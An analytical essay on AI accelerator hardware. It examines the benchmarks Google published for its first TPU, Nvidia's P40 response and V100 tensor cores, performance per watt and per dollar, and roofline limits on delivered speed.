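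The expected cost came from inference, running a trained network to answer users' requests. Inference can usually work with 8-bit whole numbers, while nearly all training at the time used floating point. The engineers designed the chip only for inference, which let them fill it with very small multipliers, and Google bought GPUs for training.

The core of the chip is a grid of 256 by 256 cells, each with an 8-bit multiplier and an adder. It works in the same way as the smaller grids of the later TPUs, in which each cell holds one weight and passes on a running total:

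1. Loading a block of weights takes 256 clock ticks, and the chip can load the next block while it is still using the current one.
2. The inputs enter from the left, slightly staggered, so that the calculation crosses the grid as a diagonal wave.
3. At every tick, 256 totals leave the bottom of the grid for a set of 32-bit stores, where the chip adds up the parts of layers that are too big for one block.
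4. A separate circuit applies the neurons' simple function and puts the results in a 24-megabyte buffer on the chip, ready for the next layer.

The grid performs 65,536 multiply-adds per clock tick. Each counts as two operations, and the chip runs at 700 million ticks a second, so its peak is 65,536 × 2 × 700 million = 91.8 trillion operations per second, which Google rounds to 92 trillion. Nvidia's K80 GPU, as Google ran it, had a peak of 2.8 trillion FP32 operations per second per die, so the TPU's peak was 33 times as high.

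Shorter numbers account for only part of the TPU's speed advantage over the K80. The TPU can multiply 16-bit integers at a quarter of its full speed, or 23 trillion operations per second, which is about eight times the K80's peak. The step from 16 bits to 8 therefore contributes a factor of four. The remaining factor of eight comes from both the large grid and the change from 32-bit floating point to 16-bit integers.

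The chip also omits most of the control circuitry of a CPU or GPU, so control logic takes up only 2% of its area. Its predictable calculation times mattered a great deal in the test.

### Six programs and a deadline

Jouppi and colleagues tested six programs from Google's own services, which represented 95% of the TPU's work in July 2016. Two were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer. Two were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process sequences such as sentences, and two were convolutional networks (CNNs), which use sliding filters. They compared the TPU with an 18-core Intel Haswell CPU and the K80. The speeds in the table are per die and account for the host server's work for each accelerator.

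| Program | Share of TPU use | K80 relative to CPU | TPU relative to CPU | TPU relative to K80 | TPU's delivered speed, trillion operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | 61% with MLP1 | 2.5 | 41.0 | 16.7 | 12.3 |
| MLP1 | | 0.3 | 18.5 | 60.0 | 9.7 |
| LSTM0 | 29% with LSTM1 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 8.0 | 3.7 |
| LSTM1 | | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| CNN0 | 5% with CNN1 | 1.6 | 40.3 | 25.4 | 86.0 |
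| CNN1 | | 2.7 | 71.0 | 26.3 | 14.1 |
| Geometric mean | | 1.1 | 14.5 | 13.2 | – |
| Mean weighted by use | | 1.9 | 29.2 | 15.3 | – |

(The delivered speeds leave out the host server's time.)

The headline range of 15 to 30 comes from the two weighted means, 15.3 against the GPU and 29.2 against the CPU. Results for individual programs ranged from no advantage on LSTM1 to 71-fold on CNN1. The weighted means also depend largely on one program, MLP0, because the published shares and speeds imply that it makes up more than half of the mix.

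Four of the six programs used only a small part of the TPU's speed because its memory could not deliver weights fast enough. To run at full speed, the grid has to use each weight about 1,350 times before replacing it. MLP0 uses each weight once per request and handles requests in batches of 200, so it uses each weight only 200 times. The memory supplies 34 billion weights a second, which limits MLP0 to 34 billion × 200 × 2 = 13.6 trillion operations per second, and the chip delivered 12.3 trillion. CNN0, a convolutional network, came close to the chip's peak because it applies the same weights at many positions in the image.

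MLP0's developer required the chip to answer 99% of requests within 7 milliseconds. Larger batches are more efficient but make each request wait longer. The CPU and the K80 had to use batches of 16 to meet or come close to the limit (the CPU took 7.2 milliseconds), while the TPU could use batches of 200.

| MLP0 requests per second | CPU | K80 | TPU | TPU relative to CPU | TPU relative to K80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
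| With the response-time limit | 5,482 | 13,461 | 225,000 | 41 | 17 |
| With larger batches | 13,194 | 36,465 | 280,000 | 21 | 7.7 |

The response-time limit roughly doubled the TPU's lead on MLP0, its most important program. With batches of 64, the K80 took 8.3 milliseconds, slightly over the 7-millisecond limit, and handled 2.7 times as many requests as it could within the limit. In 2014, the developers of LSTM1 had set a limit of 10 milliseconds for their program, which they later tightened to 7. If MLP0's limit had been 10 milliseconds, the TPU's lead over the K80 would have been less than eightfold. The limit belongs in the test because Google's services required it, but a company that processes images overnight would see a much smaller gain.

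### Watts in place of dollars

Google's aim was better cost-performance, but the paper contains no prices. Jouppi and colleagues explain that the price of thousands of chips depends on negotiations between companies, and Google could not publish such prices or data that might reveal them. They use performance per watt instead, because power correlates with the total cost of owning a server. They report both "total" performance per watt, which includes the host server's power, and "incremental" performance per watt, which subtracts it.

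The difference can be reproduced from the servers' rated power. A server with two CPUs is rated at 504 watts. Adding four TPUs raises the rating to 861 watts, and the four TPUs do 4 × 29.2 / 2 = 58 times the work of the two CPUs.

- **Total:** the TPU server needs 861/504 = 1.7 times the power, so its performance per watt is 34 times as high.
- **Incremental:** the TPUs alone add 357 watts, or 0.71 times the power of the CPU server, so the figure rises to 83.

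Against the K80, the corresponding weighted figures are 16 (total) and 29 (incremental). The headline's "30 to 80 times" refers to the two incremental figures, 29 against the K80 and 83 against the CPU. Jouppi and colleagues write that the incremental figure was Google's justification for building the chip. That figure makes sense for a company that already owns servers with room in them, but the total figure is the right one for a company that has to buy servers, since a TPU can't run without a host. The incremental comparison with the CPU especially favors the TPU, because it counts a whole server for the CPU and little more than the card for the TPU.

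Watts are also an imperfect substitute for dollars. Nvidia's P40, a GPU from late 2016, is rated at 250 watts and could cost over $5,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Pits Tesla P40 Inference GPU Against Google’s TPU*. Running it at full power for three years would use about 6,600 kilowatt-hours, or some $660 of electricity at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The equipment to supply power and cooling adds to this, but the GPU's purchase price is probably still the largest expense.

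The error could go in either direction. The TPU's advantage per dollar may have been larger than its advantage per watt, because Google paid no chip vendor's profit margin on it and its die was at most half the size of the Haswell CPU's. But Google also had to spread the cost of designing the TPU over the chips it built, and the TPU saved less electricity when it was not busy. Running CNN0 at 10% load, it used 88% of the power it used at full load, compared with 56% for the CPU.

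### The K80 and the 32-bit CPU

The K80 was a reasonable alternative for Google in 2015. Like the TPU, it was made with a 28-nanometre process, and researchers often trained networks on it. Jouppi and colleagues excluded Nvidia's newer Maxwell generation because it lacked the protection against memory errors that Google required. But Nvidia had designed the K80's architecture, Kepler, in 2009, before deep learning became an important market. The K80 also had no fast 8-bit mode, so the comparison combines the effects of a new kind of chip and a new number format.

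Google also ran the K80 without its boost mode, which can raise the clock from 560 to 875 MHz. Software controls this mode, and it stays on for at least hundreds of milliseconds at a time, so Google would have had to supply power and cooling as if it were always on, and to put fewer cards in each server. When Jouppi and colleagues tested boost mode on LSTM1, the K80 ran 1.4 times as fast but used 1.3 times as much power, so its speed per watt was only 1.1 times as high. If the other programs gained as much, the TPU's weighted average speed would fall from 15 to about 11 times the K80's, but its lead in speed per watt would hardly change.

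Counting dies instead of cards also increases the TPU's measured speedup. A K80 card contains two dies, so the TPU was a little under eight times as fast as a whole card. The per-watt figures avoid this problem because they compare whole servers.

The treatment of the CPU matters more. Haswell has instructions for 8-bit arithmetic, and one of the six networks ran about 3.5 times as fast when Google's engineers used them. This is close to the threefold gain that Vanhoucke and colleagues had found at Google in 2011. Writing such code took significant work, so the engineers did it for only one network, and they then reported FP32 results for all six to keep the comparison uniform. They acknowledge that if every network gained as much, the TPU's incremental advantage per watt would drop from 41–83 times to 12–24. (The lower end of each range is the geometric mean and the upper end the weighted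 mean.)

Under the same assumption, the TPU's weighted speed advantage over the CPU would fall from 29 times to 8 times. The 8-bit CPU would be about 1.8 times as fast as a K80 die, and more efficient when the host's power is included. The TPU's strongest rival would then be an ordinary CPU running well-written 8-bit code rather than the K80. However, five of the six speed-ups are guesses, and the LSTMs might gain less than the others.

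### Nvidia's answer with the P40

Huang responded for Nvidia within a week of the paper's release. Tyson (2017) reports in *Nvidia responds to Google TPU benchmarking comparison* that Huang agreed that AI services need accelerators but pointed out that Nvidia had never optimised Kepler for deep learning. He offered the P40 as a better comparison, since it ran trained networks 26 times as fast as the K80. Google had put the TPU at 13 times the K80's speed, so by Huang's reckoning the P40 was twice as fast as the TPU.

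This calculation combines results from different tests. Huang's 13 is the geometric mean over Google's six programs. Nvidia could not run those programs because they were private. Its figures came from its own tests with GoogLeNet, an open-source convolutional network, as The Next Platform's *Does Google's TPU Investment Make Sense Going Forward?* explains. Google found the TPU 25 and 26 times as fast as the K80 on its own two convolutional networks. If the two companies measured the K80 in the same way, the P40 and the TPU were about equally fast on this kind of network. However, convolutional networks made up only 5% of the TPU's work.

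NVIDIA (2016) lists the P40's peak as 47 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about half the TPU's. That is at most 17 times the peak of a K80 die without boost, so a 26-fold gain in delivered speed must come partly from better use of the hardware. Tom's Hardware considers support for 8-bit arithmetic perhaps the main cause of the gain. It also names improved software and the move to a 16-nanometre process, which roughly doubled performance per watt. The P40's memory was also about ten times as fast as the TPU's.

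The TPU keeps its lead in work per watt when the chips are compared without their host servers. The P40 is rated at 250 watts, 3.3 times the TPU's 75, so the TPU did 1.7 times as much work per watt if the P40 was twice as fast, and 3.3 times as much if the two were equally fast. Counting the host server helps the P40. If four P40s shared a 504-watt host, as four TPUs did, they would do about 15% more work per watt than the TPUs if they were twice as fast, which is Huang's figure, and much less if the chips were equally fast.

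Jouppi and colleagues had anticipated the objection, replying that the P40 was not available in early 2015 and that nobody could know how much of its peak it would deliver within Google's time limits. They also said that a comparison with newer GPUs should allow for a newer TPU. In their computer model, giving the TPU the K80's faster type of memory multiplied its weighted speed by 3.9, or by 3.2 after allowing for the host, while raising the server's rated power only from 861 to about 900 watts.

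The point about dates is fair when judging Google's decision, since Google could not have bought a P40 in 2015. The improved TPU is a weaker argument, because Google's engineers had modelled it but not built it, and faster memory would do little for convolutional networks, the type Nvidia had tested. The P40 is also relevant to how long the TPU's lead lasted. Nvidia planned to ship the chip in October 2016, about a year and a half after Google put the TPU into service.

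### Seven years of progress

In May 2016, before Google had published any measurements of the TPU, Jouppi (2016) wrote in *Google supercharges machine learning tasks with TPU custom chip* that TPUs delivered "an order of magnitude better-optimized performance per watt". He called this roughly equivalent to seven years of technological progress, or three generations of Moore's law.

The arithmetic is roughly right, because three doublings give a factor of 8, and a tenfold gain takes 6.6 years at one doubling every two years. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, claimed the tenfold advantage over all commercially available GPUs and FPGAs, as quoted in CIO's *Google's Tensor Processing Unit said to advance Moore's Law*. The 2017 paper measured only one GPU, so it doesn't establish a claim that broad.

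AI Impacts' formula shows how much the answer depends on which chip the TPU is compared with. The earlier trend in performance per watt is uncertain, so the table uses growth rates of 30% a year, close to the long-run growth in GPU price-performance, and 41% a year, a doubling every two years. The ranges for the K80 and the CPU run from the geometric to the weighted mean.

| Compared with | TPU's advantage per watt | Years at 30% | Years at 41% |
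|---|---|---|---|
| Google's 2016 statement | 10 | 8.8 | 6.6 |
| K80, incremental | 25–29 | 12–13 | 9.3–9.7 |
| K80, total | 14–16 | 10–11 | 7.6–8.0 |
| CPU in FP32, total | 17–34 | 11–13 | 8.2–10 |
| CPU in 8 bits, incremental | 12–24 | 9.5–12 | 7.2–9.2 |
| CPU in 8 bits, total | 4.9–9.7 | 6.0–8.7 | 4.6–6.6 |
| P40, rated chip power | 1.7–3.3 | 3.4–6.1 | 3.0–5.0 |

(The P40 row adds 1.5 years because the TPU entered service that much earlier. Both rows for the 8-bit CPU assume a 3.5-fold gain on every program.)

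Google's statement was modest compared with its own later measurements. The chip was roughly 8 to 13 years ahead of the K80, which reaches AI Impacts' ten-year threshold at the slower growth rate. If the CPU runs 8-bit code and the host's power is included, the lead falls to about 5 to 9 years, and seven is near the middle of that range. Compared with the P40, the lead is three to six years. This last range may understate the jump, because the P40 also gained from the move to 8-bit arithmetic and was probably above the old trend.

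The smaller P4, which Nvidia planned to ship a month after the P40, was a closer match, with the same 75-watt rating as the TPU and a little less than half the P40's speed. Tom's Hardware estimated that it might be only slightly slower than the TPU, which would mean GPUs had nearly caught up in performance per watt in under two years. But if the P40 only equalled the TPU's speed, the P4 would have been about half as fast as the TPU.

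Jim Babcock questioned the seven-year claim soon after Google made it, in *What Google’s TPUs Mean for AI Timing and Safety*. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, republished his analysis. Babcock called the claim "slight hyperbole" and tried to work out where a tenfold gain could come from. Nvidia's GPUs devoted chip space to 64-bit units that neural networks don't need, and performed 16-bit arithmetic on 32-bit units in a special mode. A TPU could leave out the 64-bit units and other unused functions. He was not sure that these differences added up to a full tenfold gain.

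Google had disclosed very little at the time, and Babcock didn't know two important facts about the chip. It used 8-bit integers, which makes a large gain easier to explain. It also couldn't train networks, although he assumed that it did. He expected researchers to be able to run more experiments, but that doesn't follow for training, which the first TPU didn't directly affect. Huang had stressed that the chip couldn't train networks in his first public reaction, according to CIO's *Nvidia chief downplays challenge from Google’s AI chip*.

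Babcock's main argument holds up better. He thought the move to specialised chips was inevitable and would bring a one-time gain. He argued that people who had forecast AI progress from the previous year's rapid advances should therefore lower their forecasts, because part of those advances could not recur, while people who had extrapolated Moore's law should raise theirs. He also thought it safer for the jump to come early, since a sudden increase in computing power when AI was already near human ability could leave researchers little time to study it. Nvidia added 8-bit arithmetic soon afterwards, which fits his view that the switch was inevitable.

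## Nvidia's tensor cores of 2017

In May 2017 Nvidia announced the V100, the first chip of its Volta generation and the first with tensor cores. Unlike Google's first TPU, the V100 could train networks, and any company could buy it. Nvidia claimed that the tensor cores gave it 12 times the peak speed of its predecessor, the P100, for training and 6 times for inference. When Nvidia trained a complete network on both chips, the V100 was at most about three times as fast.

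### The work of one clock tick

A tensor core computes D = A × B + C, where each letter stands for a 4-by-4 matrix. Each of the 16 numbers in D is the sum of four products and one number from C, so it takes four multiply-adds. The whole step takes 16 × 4 = 64 multiply-adds, and each core performs that many in every tick of the clock. NVIDIA (2017), in its white paper on the V100, gives the chip 640 tensor cores and a top clock rate of 1.53 GHz. The peak speed follows:

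640 cores × 64 multiply-adds × 2 FLOP × 1.53 billion ticks per second = 125 TFLOP/s

The V100 also has 5,120 ordinary cores, each of which performs one multiply-add per clock cycle in FP32 or two in FP16. Together they reach 15.7 TFLOP/s in FP32 and 31.4 in FP16, so the tensor cores are eight times as fast as the ordinary cores running FP32 and four times as fast as the ordinary cores running FP16.

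The matrices A and B hold FP16 numbers, but the core adds up the products in FP32. The product of two 11-bit FP16 significands needs at most 22 bits, and FP32 has room for 24, so the multiplication loses no precision. The wider format matters more for the sum. Markidis, Chien and colleagues (2018), in *NVIDIA Tensor Core Programmability, Performance & Precision*, point out that the running total can be much larger than the products added to it. FP16 can represent only whole numbers between 1,024 and 2,048, so adding 0.3 to 1,500 would leave 1,500, and a long sum could lose many small terms this way. An FP32 total keeps them, which makes tensor cores suitable for mixed-precision training, which keeps only the less sensitive values in a narrow format.

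Programmers use Nvidia's interface to multiply 16-by-16 matrices, and each multiplication takes 64 of the hardware's 4-by-4 steps. Nvidia's libraries combine these blocks to multiply matrices of any size.

### The claims of 12 times and 6 times

Both claims use the same V100 speed but compare it with different P100 speeds. For training, Nvidia divides the V100's 125 TFLOP/s by the P100's 10.6 in FP32, which gives 11.8. For inference, it divides by the P100's 21.2 in FP16, which gives 5.9. *NVIDIA Volta Architecture* (Larkin, 2018) makes the same comparison with rounder numbers, 120 TFLOP/s for the V100 and 10 and 21 for the P100.

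Nvidia's white paper names the two formats, but the company's datasheet makes both claims in a sentence that mentions only "Pascal GPUs", the P100's generation. The twofold difference between the claims comes entirely from the P100's number format, though a reader of the datasheet could easily conclude that tensor cores help training twice as much as inference.

The 11.8-fold gain is the product of three changes:

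| Change | Factor |
|---|---|
| More ordinary cores and a slightly faster clock | 1.48 |
| 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones | 2 |
| Tensor cores instead of ordinary cores | 4 |

Much of the 1.48-fold rise in FP32 speed came from a larger chip. The V100's die measures 815 square millimetres and the P100's 610, so FP32 speed per square millimetre rose only about 11%. With tensor cores, 16-bit speed per square millimetre was 4.4 times as high. Nvidia rates both chips at 300 watts, so peak speed per watt rose by the same factor as peak speed. These figures fit Nvidia's statement on its developer blog that tensor cores brought their speed "at only modest area and power costs".

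Whether 6 or 12 is the better figure depends on how a buyer used the P100. One argument for starting from FP32 is that ordinary FP16 arithmetic also rounds the running total to 16 bits, which risks the losses described above. Nvidia also ran its P100s in FP32 when it measured training speed. But buyers whose networks tolerated FP16 could already have doubled their peak speed in 2016, without tensor cores.

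### Measured speed

Matrix multiplication should benefit most from tensor cores. In NVIDIA's tests with cuBLAS, its library for this task, the V100 was up to 1.8 times as fast as the P100 when both used FP32. With tensor cores, the V100 was more than 9 times as fast as the P100 in FP32, which is about three quarters of the 11.8-fold gain in peak speed.

The 1.8-fold gain is larger than the 1.48-fold gain in peak FP32 speed, so the V100 also used its ordinary cores more fully. The V100 has larger caches and faster memory, and Nvidia ran it with newer software, CUDA 9 instead of CUDA 8. Together these differences contribute a factor of about 1.2, but the benchmark doesn't separate their effects.

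Markidis and colleagues, at KTH Royal Institute of Technology and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, tested a V100 independently. Their card ran at up to 1.38 GHz, which lowered the tensor cores' peak to 112.7 TFLOP/s. The tensor cores reached 83 TFLOP/s, or 74% of that peak, when multiplying two 8,192-by-8,192 matrices. This was about three times the speed of the ordinary cores in FP16. The gap was smaller than the fourfold difference in peak speed because the ordinary cores came closer to their peak.

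Markidis and colleagues report a sixfold advantage over FP32 in some places and a sevenfold advantage in others. Their FP32 multiplication of this size took about 80 milliseconds, a rate of 13.7 TFLOP/s, so six seems the better figure. They left out the time to convert the inputs from FP32 to FP16, so a program that stores its numbers in FP32 would gain a little less.

These speeds required careful programming. A simple program that the group wrote for the tensor cores was no faster than Nvidia's FP32 library on the ordinary cores. Using the GPU's shared memory, a small store close to the cores, made the program about five times as fast. When multiplying many pairs of small (16-by-16) matrices, the tensor cores reached only 4 TFLOP/s, less than 4% of their peak, but this was still 2.5 to 12 times as fast as the FP32 library.

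Most of the gain disappears for users who need more accuracy than FP16 inputs allow. Markidis and colleagues split each FP32 matrix into two FP16 matrices, one for the rounded values and one for the rounding errors, and multiplied all four combinations. For the 8,192-by-8,192 matrices, this reduced the largest error about tenfold. But it took five times as long as a single tensor-core multiplication and saved only about a quarter of the time that plain FP32 took. They had not optimised the method, so a better version might save more.

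The V100 sped up the training of complete networks much less than it sped up matrix multiplication. When NVIDIA (2017) announced a V100 version of the DGX-1, its eight-GPU server, it promised up to three times the speed of the P100 version. In a later white paper, Nvidia compared the two versions on ResNet-50, a 50-layer image-recognition network, using five software frameworks. The V100 server trained the network up to 3.1 times as fast, and Nvidia reports similar gains for other convolutional networks. The P100s used FP32, while the V100s used mixed precision. The V100s also had faster links to one another and processed more images at a time, usually twice as many.

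One would expect a threefold gain if tensor cores speed up only part of the work. Suppose a P100 spends 62% of its training time on matrix multiplication and 38% on everything else, a split I chose to match Nvidia's result. If the V100 does the multiplications 9 times as fast and the rest 1.5 times as fast (Nvidia's figure for the gain in delivered memory bandwidth), the new time is 0.62/9 + 0.38/1.5 = 0.32 of the old one, a 3.1-fold gain. Matrix multiplication then takes only about a fifth of the time, so even infinitely fast tensor cores would raise the gain only to 3.9-fold.

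Software's share of the 3.1-fold gain is harder to estimate. Nvidia lists a single set of software versions for the test, so newer software probably explains little of the difference between the two servers. But programs could use the tensor cores only after Nvidia and the developers of frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow had adapted their code. If training speed had followed FP32 peak speed, the V100s without tensor cores would have been about 1.5 times as fast as the other server's GPUs. That leaves a factor of about 2.1 for tensor cores, 16-bit numbers, larger batches and faster links combined.

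Some users outside Nvidia doubted that real programs could come near the claimed speed. AI Impacts quotes Grigory Sapunov, who wrote a guide to deep-learning hardware, as saying he knew of nobody who had achieved such a large speed-up on real tasks.

### The gain per dollar

Nvidia sold the DGX-1 server in a P100 version and a V100 version, so its price gives a fairly clean comparison of the two chips. *NVIDIA Ships First Volta-based DGX Systems* (Oh, 2017) lists the original P100 version at $129,000 and the V100 version at $149,000, an increase of 15.5%. The newer server also had CPUs with 20 cores instead of 16, but according to The Next Platform, the two CPUs cost the same.

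The table divides each gain in speed by the increase in price and converts the result into years of progress. The first column of years uses AI Impacts' trends of a tenfold gain in 17 years for comparisons that start from FP32 and in 10 years for the one that starts from FP16. The second uses the 33% a year that Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found for all GPUs. Both columns subtract the 1.1 years between the announcements of the two servers.

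| P100 server → V100 server | Gain in speed | Gain per dollar | Years, AI Impacts' trends | Years at 33% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak, FP32 → FP32 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Peak, FP16 → tensor FP16 | 5.9 | 5.1 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Peak, FP32 → tensor FP16 | 11.8 | 10.2 | 16 | 7.0 |
| Matrix multiplication, FP32 → tensor FP16 | 9 | 7.8 | 14 | 6.1 |
| ResNet-50 training, FP32 → mixed precision | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.2 | 2.4 |

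Of the changes in peak speed, only the one from FP32 to tensor FP16 passes AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. It passes only because it combines the largest gain, 10.2-fold, with the slowest earlier trend. Against the FP16 trend, the same gain would equal only 9 years of progress. AI Impacts' faster trend for FP16 multiply-adds can't serve as the baseline, because it already includes tensor cores.

The measured gain in matrix multiplication also exceeds the threshold on the slow trend, but the gain in training does not. On that trend, a laboratory that trained networks like ResNet-50 got about six years of progress at once. If the earlier trend was 33% a year, it got two to three years. Both estimates assume that delivered speed per dollar had been growing as fast as peak speed per dollar.

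The Next Platform's own figures look much smaller because they are reductions in the cost of an operation, 18% in FP32 and nearly 80% in 16-bit arithmetic. An 80% reduction equals a fivefold gain per dollar, as in the table.

Calculating the price in other ways changes the result only a little. The Next Platform put the price at about $10,500 per P100 and $13,000 per V100, after subtracting the estimated cost of the software and the rest of the server. At those prices, the gains in peak performance per dollar are 1.2, 4.8 and 9.5 times. Some buyers did better because Nvidia offered a free upgrade to V100s to customers who bought a P100 server shortly before the V100 server came out.

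The P100 server was also a fairly expensive baseline. In 2016, The Next Platform put a server with eight of Nvidia's older K80 cards at $60,000 to $70,000 without software or support. That server offered about 1.5 times as much FP32 speed per dollar as the P100 server, using Epoch AI's figure of 8.1 TFLOP/s per card. The V100's largest gain falls from 10.2 times to about 6.7 times when measured from the K80 server, which would still take about 13 years on the slow trend.

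The V100 compares much less favourably with cheap gaming cards. The V100 server cost about 15 cents per GFLOP/s of tensor-core speed, while the lowest launch price AI Impacts had found by 2017 was 3 cents per GFLOP/s in FP32. Gaming cards lacked the V100's fast links, but a buyer who cared only about peak operations per dollar would have found no jump in the V100. Nvidia brought tensor cores to gaming cards in September 2018 with the RTX 2080 Ti, which Epoch AI lists at about 110 TFLOP/s, close to the V100's speed. Such cards probably account for the 3.2-fold improvement that AI Impacts found in the best market prices.

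### How quickly rivals caught up

AMD's best data-centre GPU of 2017, the MI25, had no matrix units. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that the V100 was 5.1 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, which implies about 25 TFLOP/s for the MI25. That is between the P100's 21 TFLOP/s and the 31 TFLOP/s that the V100 reaches with its ordinary cores. The MI25 roughly shows what a GPU of that year could do without tensor cores, so it suggests that general progress in chipmaking explains little of the V100's gain.

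Epoch AI dates Google's second TPU to May 2017, the month Nvidia announced the V100, and lists it at 45 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Google's third TPU followed a year later with about 120 TFLOP/s, nearly the same as the V100.

AMD introduced matrix units in 2020 and Intel in 2022. In Epoch AI's data, AMD's MI250X of November 2021 had a 16-bit peak of about 380 TFLOP/s, compared with 310 for Nvidia's A100. Nvidia regained the lead with the H100 in 2022, AMD's MI300X passed the H100 in December 2023, and Nvidia's B200 passed the MI300X in 2024. By 2025, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues, AMD's best GPU was 12% faster than Nvidia's.

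A 5.1-fold lead equals about seven years of progress on AI Impacts' FP16 trend, but AMD needed less than four and a half years to overtake Nvidia's best chip for the first time. Once Nvidia had shown that matrix units worked in a GPU, its competitors could adopt the same idea instead of closing the gap at the old rate.

Nvidia has kept its lead in some other formats. In 2025, its best GPU was about seven times as fast as AMD's in 32-bit arithmetic with matrix units included, and Nvidia's chips have generally been faster when each company's chips are compared in their fastest format. Del Sozzo and colleagues judge that Nvidia's CUDA software remains ahead of AMD's and Intel's in efficiency and in support from other developers. A buyer who chose AMD for its higher 16-bit peak might therefore have achieved less of that peak in practice.

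## Peak speed and delivered speed

A chip reaches its peak speed only while its arithmetic circuits have a steady supply of numbers. Between the P100 of 2016 and the B200 of 2024, Nvidia increased peak 16-bit speed by a factor of 106, but increased memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its main memory, by a factor of only 11. How much of the faster arithmetic a buyer can use therefore depends largely on how often a program reuses each number it reads.

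### The roofline

Computer architects describe this limit with the roofline model:

highest possible speed = the smaller of peak speed and (memory bandwidth × FLOP per byte)

FLOP per byte is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. On a graph, the limit on a program's speed rises with FLOP per byte until it reaches peak speed, then stays flat. Programs on the slope are memory-bound, so faster arithmetic doesn't help them. The slope ends where FLOP per byte equals peak speed divided by memory bandwidth.

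| Chip | Peak 16-bit speed, TFLOP/s | Memory bandwidth, TB/s | FLOP per byte needed for peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 21.2 | 0.73 | 29 |
| V100 | 125 | 0.90 | 139 |
| H100 | 990 | 3.35 | 295 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 8.0 | 281 |

Tensor cores account for most of the first increase. With its ordinary cores, the V100 would need only 35 FLOP per byte. The requirement stopped rising with the B200 because bandwidth grew slightly more than 16-bit speed. *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series* lists the B200's bandwidth as 2.4 times the H100's.

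Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a layer that processes *b* tokens together, each 16-bit weight takes up 2 bytes and is used in 2*b* FLOP, so the program performs about *b* FLOP per byte, ignoring the layer's inputs and outputs. The program therefore has to process about 29 tokens at once to reach the P100's peak, and about 295 to reach the H100's.

Training easily meets this requirement because it processes thousands of tokens together. With 4,096 tokens, a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs performs about 1,365 FLOP per byte moved, counting the inputs and outputs as well as the weights. But the steps between the matrix multiplications remain memory-bound because they do little arithmetic on each number, which helps explain why the V100 trained ResNet-50 only about three times as fast as the P100.

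Generating text requires much more memory traffic per calculation. A model usually produces one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. For a single user, the chip reads every weight it needs, uses it once, and reads it again for the next token. At 1 FLOP per byte, the P100 could reach 3.4% of its peak and the H100 only 0.3%. The B200 could generate this text at most 11 times as fast as the P100, and tensor cores would not contribute to that gain.

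Serving many users together lets the chip reuse each weight, but it doesn't remove the problem. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026), a report on an open benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, divides inference into two phases, prefill and decode. During prefill, the model processes the user's whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. During decode, it generates the answer, and at every step it has to read stored results for all of that user's earlier text. Different users can't normally share those results.

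Larger groups also make each user wait longer. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports a test in which raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each GPU's total output from about 5,900 to 200.

The roofline is an upper limit, and real programs can fall far below it. Eight B200s can together read 64 TB/s. GLM-5, a large language model, needs to read about 21 GB of weights per token in NVFP4, so bandwidth would allow one user about 3,047 tokens per second. The fastest result from conventional software on long prompts was 181 tokens per second, on newer GB300 chips. TileRT, a program that keeps the GPU running continuously instead of launching thousands of short routines, reached 340 on eight B200s in FP8. FP8 weights take twice as many bytes as NVFP4 weights, so this was about 22% of the bandwidth limit for FP8. SemiAnalysis attributes the gap to delays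 in starting and synchronising routines, and notes that memory latency has not improved even though bandwidth has.

### Bandwidth per dollar and shorter numbers

For memory-bound work, the right measure of progress is memory bandwidth per dollar, not FLOP/s per dollar. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that on Nvidia's data-center GPUs, bandwidth per dollar grew by 4.6% to 7.8% a year, depending on the type of memory included, while peak 16-bit speed per dollar grew by 41% a year. At these rates, the same money would buy 1.6 to 2.1 times as much bandwidth and 31 times as much peak 16-bit speed after ten years.

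In 2016, Nvidia began using high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which has a much wider connection to the chip than ordinary graphics memory. The P100, which used HBM, had 2.2 times the bandwidth of the best data-center GPU of the previous generation. But GPUs with HBM cost more, and the trend in bandwidth per dollar is nearly the same whether or not they are included.

Shorter number formats help memory-bound work because each number takes fewer bytes. Suppose a B200 generates text for one user with a model of 70 billion weights and has to read all of them for every token:

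| Format | Weights to read | Time per token | Highest possible tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 140 GB | 17.5 ms | 57 |
| FP8 | 70 GB | 8.8 ms | 114 |
| NVFP4 | 39 GB | 4.9 ms | 203 |

(The NVFP4 row includes the shared scales.)

Halving the bits in a number format doubles the speed limit for memory-bound work, the sloped part of the roofline, and usually doubles peak speed, the flat part. Tensor cores raise only the flat part. If bandwidth per dollar grows by 5% to 8% a year, doubling the memory-bound limit equals about 9 to 15 years of progress, so low precision could cause a larger jump for text generation than for training. Owners of older GPUs can also get part of this gain, because software can store weights in 4 or 8 bits and convert them to 16 bits just before multiplying.

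### Utilization in large training runs

Utilization is delivered speed divided by peak speed. For language models, engineers usually count only the operations the model requires, which in training is about 6 FLOP per weight for every token. In NVIDIA's *Performance*, a page of benchmark results, an H100 training a model with 405 billion weights processes 311 tokens per second. Its delivered speed is therefore 6 × 405 billion × 311, or about 756 TFLOP/s. NVIDIA reports 784 TFLOP/s, probably because it also counts the operations that compare tokens with one another. The H100's peak in FP8 is 1,980 TFLOP/s, so NVIDIA's figure gives a utilization of 40%.

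This result is fairly typical. Epoch AI gives a range of 20% to 70% for machine-learning training and 5% to 20% for common supercomputing tasks.

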